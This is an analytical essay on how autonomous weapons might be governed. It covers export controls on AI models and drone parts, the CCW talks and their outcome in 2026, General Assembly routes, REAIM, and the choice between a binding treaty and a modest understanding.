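In January 2025, the United States issued a rule controlling exports of some AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them, starting at 10²⁶ operations. It withdrew the rule that May. YOLOv8s, an image-recognition model, needs about 29 billion operations to process a picture and roughly three times as many to learn from one. Its developers trained it on 118,000 pictures, using each one 500 times, which took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 20-millionth of the threshold. A limit low enough to cover YOLOv8s would also cover most of the world's image-recognition models.

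Controls on data are more promising. A public model can find a truck in a clear photograph, but it will do worse on a camouflaged howitzer seen through a cheap camera in fog. Improving it takes labelled footage of real targets. By late 2024 OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had collected about two million hours of video from drone crews. Governments can classify such footage and the models trained on it, share them only with allies that promise not to pass them on, and encrypt the models installed on drones. These measures protect the best models until an enemy recovers one from an unexploded drone.

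### Whether controls slow anyone down

Supporters hope controls will make autonomous weapons slower to obtain, more expensive and less reliable, which would give defenders time to prepare. They do not expect controls to stop everyone from getting the weapons. The best evidence that controls raise prices comes from the sanctions on Russia. The Bank of Finland's research institute found that the prices Russia paid for controlled goods from China rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while other countries paid about 9% more for similar goods.

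That is a large increase, but it may not greatly reduce the number of weapons a group can buy. Suppose a group has $100,000 and a drone costs $2,000, including $300 for the computer, so the group can afford 50. If the computer becomes 87% more expensive, each drone costs $2,261 and the group can still afford 44. Controls on a single cheap part have little effect unless they make it unavailable or also raise the price of nearly everything else.

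Critics point out that a country that refuses to sell leaves the market to other sellers. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann. China then began exporting them, and by 2019 another 18 countries had obtained some, 11 of them from China. American restraint probably delayed some of those buyers by several years, but it did not stop them from getting armed drones, and it left Washington with less say over how they used them.

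Governments also arm their partners on purpose. Iran supplied the Houthis with drones and drone parts despite a UN embargo, and helped Russia build its own factory for Shahed drones. In 2025 Amnesty International traced Chinese guided bombs used by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan, to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. Militaries can also copy weapons they have never bought. In December 2025 the US military announced a squadron of attack drones modelled on the Shahed.

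Software for autonomous weapons can be copied freely, but someone still has to make it work with a particular camera, motor and fuse, and test it until the weapon stops hitting the wrong targets. In 2016 the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that advanced drones need engineering and support that most states lack. Small drones need much less of both, and AI coding tools are reducing the need for skilled programmers, so this work probably causes less delay than it used to. Armed groups may also care less than armies about hitting the wrong targets.

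Successful limits on autonomous weapons might resemble those on anti-personnel mines. After most states banned the mines in the 1997 treaty, the legal trade almost stopped, even among many governments that had not joined. Armed groups then made their own, and in several recent years improvised mines have caused more casualties than factory-made ones. A ban on transferring autonomous weapons that target people could similarly cut off most of the supply of well-made ones without preventing crude ones. Several European countries that border Russia have since left the mine treaty, so even this success depended on states having fairly little fear of invasion.

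### The objection from poorer states

Many developing countries see export controls as a way for a group of rich suppliers to decide what everyone else may have. The parts in the table are also used in drones that spray crops, map floods and, in Rwanda, have delivered blood to hospitals since 2016. A company in Nairobi that waits four months for a licence to import thermal cameras may lose its contract to a foreign competitor, while an army with a procurement office and friendly suppliers is hardly affected by the delay.

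The eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties adopted in 2019 reflect both sides of this dispute. One is that states should consider the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups when they develop or buy such weapons. Another is that measures taken under the convention should not hamper "access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

The objection also has a military version, which is that states with large arsenals would keep their autonomous weapons while denying them to states that might most need cheap ones. Ukraine held off a much larger army partly with drones built from imported civilian parts, and strict controls on those parts in 2021 would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Supporters can answer that civilians in poorer countries, such as Sudan, Mali and Colombia, are also among those most exposed to armed groups with drones.

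Controls that depend on the buyer and the quantity do the least damage to legitimate trade. A supplier could sell a few cameras or processors to anyone, and ask questions only about bulk orders, explosives-related parts and models trained on military footage. Exporters could also promise a decision within a fixed time and help importing countries set up their own checks. The Arms Trade Treaty's voluntary fund, which has paid for 119 national projects according to the ATT Secretariat, already does some of this work for conventional arms.

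## Negotiating an agreement among many states

Export controls don't restrict suppliers that stay outside them, and most other procedures are also less useful when important states don't take part. The CCW is an obvious place to bring those states together, because its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye, but any one party can block a decision.

### What one state can block

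Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a treaty, or even a meeting's agenda, without allies or a good argument. Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November 2026, the first day of the seventh review conference, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

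Supporters and opponents of a treaty both have a veto, but it gives supporters less leverage. If supporters block a weak text, they get no text at all, which suits states that want no new rules. Supporters therefore usually settle for the weak text late on the last night of a conference.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that dislikes one could let the others adopt it and stay out. Russia and the United States evidently think that staying out would still harm them, probably because other states would judge them by the protocol's standards anyway.

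States may be able to get round the veto within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties (65 of the 128) can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Panama told a preparatory meeting in September that the option would be interesting to explore, according to the United Nations transcript. But the article requires the "full participation" of the states present, and the parties have always adopted protocols by consensus, so Russia would argue that it could block a new protocol at the conference too.

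### How the experts' text was built

In 2023 the parties asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This wording let supporters of a treaty treat the work as a first draft and opponents treat it as a discussion paper.

The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the states' proposals at the first session and combined them into one draft, the "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and two revisions of a single part on consecutive days in September 2025. Working from a single draft moved delegates from general speeches to arguments over wording. In den Bosch turned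 the text into a draft report in July 2026.

Standards on predictability, traceability and reliability, which would make accidents easier to investigate, appeared in some versions of the text but not others. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants at informal talks early in 2026 noted that this language had been dropped. Ireland later recalled that it was in the chair's version of 5 June. It was removed for good in the final week. On 4 September the group suspended its formal session with the text unfinished, then reconvened at 7:30 p.m. and adopted the report.

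The following week, Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations". It said that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute" to a text developed over three years. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil regretted the loss of the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorize major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland confirmed that the group had also removed the duty to review weapons after modification.

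According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the report still calls for states to operate the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or neutralize a weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. Governments may not transfer responsibility to a machine.

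### The decision of November 2026

Governments came to the review conference with very different plans for the next stage. The table is based on Nihon Jiji Shimbun's comparison of the working papers with the outcome.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
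| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal form | 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the compromise proposal was weakened in closed talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed it. By Thursday evening, its key passages were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly objected to both phrases and said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept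 negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference's final document gives the experts two years to develop the instrument by consensus. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the adopted version, they are to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, set out measures that help states comply, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In their report to the parties' 2028 meeting, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, also reports that the mandate lasts two years and postpones the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework.

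The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called this a "significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Each of these judgements has some merit. The experts now have to write an instrument, not just list its elements, and diplomats who draft a text by consensus are in practice negotiating it. But they have 20 days of meetings for this, after needing 30 for the elements, and any party can still veto both the text and the recommendation on its form. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than the verb, because the experts could now fulfil their mandate without adding any bans. The mandate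 covers procedures better, since it explicitly includes measures that help states comply.

### Why governments disagree

The United States argued in its working paper of 4 November that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is reasonable for testing methods, which may be out of date within a few years. It is weak for a rule against targeting people, which would not need updating with each new model. A government can also abandon a non-binding text as easily as it can revise one.

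In September, the American delegation also asked for subgroups on legal and technical issues and for voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their obligations. It called these exchanges a confidence-building measure useful in itself.

Russia agrees that existing law is enough. It says autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with humanitarian law. It wants the experts' group to remain "a forum for discussions" and calls talks in any other forum counterproductive. Together, these positions would confine the subject to a body where Russia has a veto.

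China says less about its reasons. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention, on a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features, including that nobody can stop them once started and that they kill indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban and still build everything it plans to.

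India wants more time. It argues that the technology is changing quickly, that rules should not hold back research or stigmatize the technology, and that states "inhabit different security realities". The last point is a serious concern because India borders China and Pakistan, but Pakistan is in the same region and has called for a ban since 2013. Like the United States, India would welcome a forum where states compare how they apply the agreed elements.

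Israel stressed in September that the report settles nothing about a future instrument, and praised the CCW as the right place to continue the work. Türkiye, which opposes any binding instrument, accepted the text only as a "technical reference".

European governments hold different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a protocol in 2027. Austria fears that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Norway and Switzerland want a binding instrument but would combine it with guidelines or political commitments. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but put more weight on consensus and on unresolved technical questions such as testing. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without saying it must be binding, and Britain asked for a mandate with broad support.

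Supporters of a treaty respond to calls for more discussion by arguing that, after more than ten years, states should settle the open questions in negotiations instead of using them as a reason to postpone negotiations. Panama proposed at one meeting that if the experts were only going to repeat themselves, they should meet for no more than five days a year. The ICRC told the same meeting that the group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The ICRC wants a protocol that bans both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

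### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and journalists cite several figures for how many states support the treaty. These figures count different acts, so presenting them as a trend is misleading.

| Number | What the states did | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | Voted in the General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October 2026 on a call for CCW parties to move towards negotiations | Whether the result should be binding |
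| 98 | Spoke at the November conference in support of a binding instrument, or as open to one | What the instrument should prohibit |
| More than 70 | Endorsed the experts' text by September 2026 as a basis for negotiations | Whether they want a treaty or a political text |
| 47 | Joined a statement that Brazil delivered in September 2026 | The views of states that spoke separately, such as the African group |

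The first figure comes from Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The second comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Jurist gives the looser description, which includes states that are merely open to an instrument. The third comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, Stop Killer Robots' own monitoring project. Brazil's 47 did not include every supporter, and it left out the African parties, for whom Algeria made a separate statement. Ireland added the two groups together when it said that a majority of the parties wanted negotiations.

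At least 65 of the 163 states that voted yes in New York were not among the 98 in Geneva. Some of them are not parties to the CCW, and others may favour talks without wanting a binding result. The votes against are a better guide to a treaty's prospects, because they came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, so its position has changed within three years and could change again.

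### The General Assembly and the UN exchanges

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but it can start treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty text. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, the treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China, Russia and India abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia and India have not.

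The Assembly can also address subjects that the CCW cannot easily cover. The convention regulates armed conflict, but an uncrewed boat is most likely to start an unwanted war in peacetime. Police use of autonomous weapons is also largely outside the convention.

In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges on military AI as a result of resolutions led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The exchanges focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, so they are a natural place to discuss decision-support systems such as Maven. States could use such meetings to agree on what counts as an incident or to compile a list of contact points. But they cannot adopt rules there, and the United States and Russia opposed resolutions on military AI in 2025.

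### REAIM and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits invite companies and researchers as well as governments, and each state decides whether to sign the closing document. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

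At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China did not sign. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, since each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while rivals do not.

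The falling number may mean that governments like these texts less as they become more concrete. But delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, which have little to do with the texts' content.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers much of what an agreement on autonomous weapons could contain: legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, auditable methods, training, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it. They included Israel and Türkiye, which both resist binding rules, but not Russia or China.

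The endorsing states met in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare their practices. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but the effort has shown little public sign of activity since the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Allies can still use the text as a list of commitments. The meetings depended on American officials to convene them, and another government would probably have to take over that job for them to continue.

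### A treaty among willing states

Campaigners against landmines took the best-known route around the CCW. In May 1996, the convention's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited any state that wanted a ban to come back and sign one by the end of 1997. The negotiators' rules let them adopt the text by a two-thirds vote if they could not agree. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and, when the others refused, did not join. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

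Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules outside the CCW. But South Africa, which supports a treaty and wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing forums could deepen divisions. Singapore objected that a binding instrument could hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities.

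The mine treaty partly answers Singapore's point. The United States never joined, yet its forces hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. However, in 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine, where Russia, which has not joined either, has used its own on a large scale. A treaty can influence states outside it, but that influence is weakest in the kind of war they keep the weapons for.

### Which route suits which procedure

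| Procedure | Most suitable route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters | Agreements between navies and air forces that meet each other | Mostly a peacetime problem, with details that depend on the region |
| First notice of an incident | Channels between rivals, with standard terms and contact lists from the UN | Rivals need it most, but any state may need to reach another |
| Comparing legal reviews and tests | The Geneva experts' group | The United States and India have both asked for such exchanges |
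| Audits and shared test data | Allies, building on the Political Declaration or REAIM | Requires trust with secrets |
| Limits on transfers | Supplier groups and the Arms Trade Treaty | Exporters already have licensing systems |
| Rules for decision-support systems | The UN exchanges and REAIM | Outside the Geneva definition |
| A ban on targeting people, with inspectors | A treaty adopted by vote or among willing states | One objector could block it in the CCW |

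The choice is not final for any of these. For example, two navies could agree on signals for uncrewed boats and later offer them to a regional symposium, as happened with rules for crewed ships in the Pacific. It would be much harder to start with a vague principle that all UN members accept and then agree on details such as the radio frequency on which a destroyer can call a boat's operators.

### A broad treaty or a modest understanding

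The hardest choice is between strong rules that the leading military powers reject and weak ones that they accept. A rule for encounters helps most when both sides follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parties to a strong treaty operate 30% of the world's uncrewed craft, and that craft meet at random. Both sides would be parties in only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of encounters. If the treaty prevented 80% of the wrongful clashes in those encounters, it would prevent about 7% of all wrongful clashes.

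A modest understanding that covered 90% of the craft would apply to both sides in 81% of encounters. It would prevent as many clashes as the treaty if it stopped 9% of those that would otherwise occur in those encounters. In practice, the understanding would compare even better, because the most dangerous encounters are between rivals such as the United States and China, neither of which would have joined the treaty.

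Each state that joins a ban on weapons that target people reduces the danger, even if others do not join. In the same example, the treaty would remove such weapons from forces with 30% of the craft, while an understanding that did not mention them would remove none. It is therefore close to essential that the leading powers take part in agreements on encounters and incident notices, but only desirable that they join a ban.

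The understanding also has to change someone's behavior. If governments promise only what they already do, it prevents nothing, however many sign. Türkiye reads the September report as creating no new obligations, which comes close to such a promise. A voluntary exchange about testing could fail in the same way if states only submitted copies of their official policies.

States can sometimes have both a weaker agreement that major military powers accept and a stricter one among willing states. The 1996 mine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) require anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and many of them to destroy themselves within 30 days. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted those rules, while most other countries went on to join the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. For cluster munitions, willing states agreed on a ban in 2008, but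 about 50 states rejected weaker CCW rules in 2011, partly because they thought a weak protocol would make the weapons respectable again. As a result, Russia, China and the United States ended up with no specific treaty limits on cluster munitions.

Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that the modest agreement is easier to get if it comes first. The argument for waiting until 2028 is that pursuing a separate treaty now could keep the CCW from agreeing on the modest rules it might still produce. But armies are buying these weapons in the meantime, and Russia could use the next two years as it used the last week of the talks. Supporters of a treaty could limit the harm from waiting by drafting a text now and saying they will take it to the General Assembly or a separate conference if the experts fail. This would also weaken the veto, because blocking the weak CCW text would no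 longer guarantee that there was no text at all.

Governments can begin the exchanges of practice before settling any of this. At the experts' next meeting, from 1 to 5 March 2027, governments could bring descriptions of how they test and review autonomous weapons without first deciding whether the instrument will be binding.
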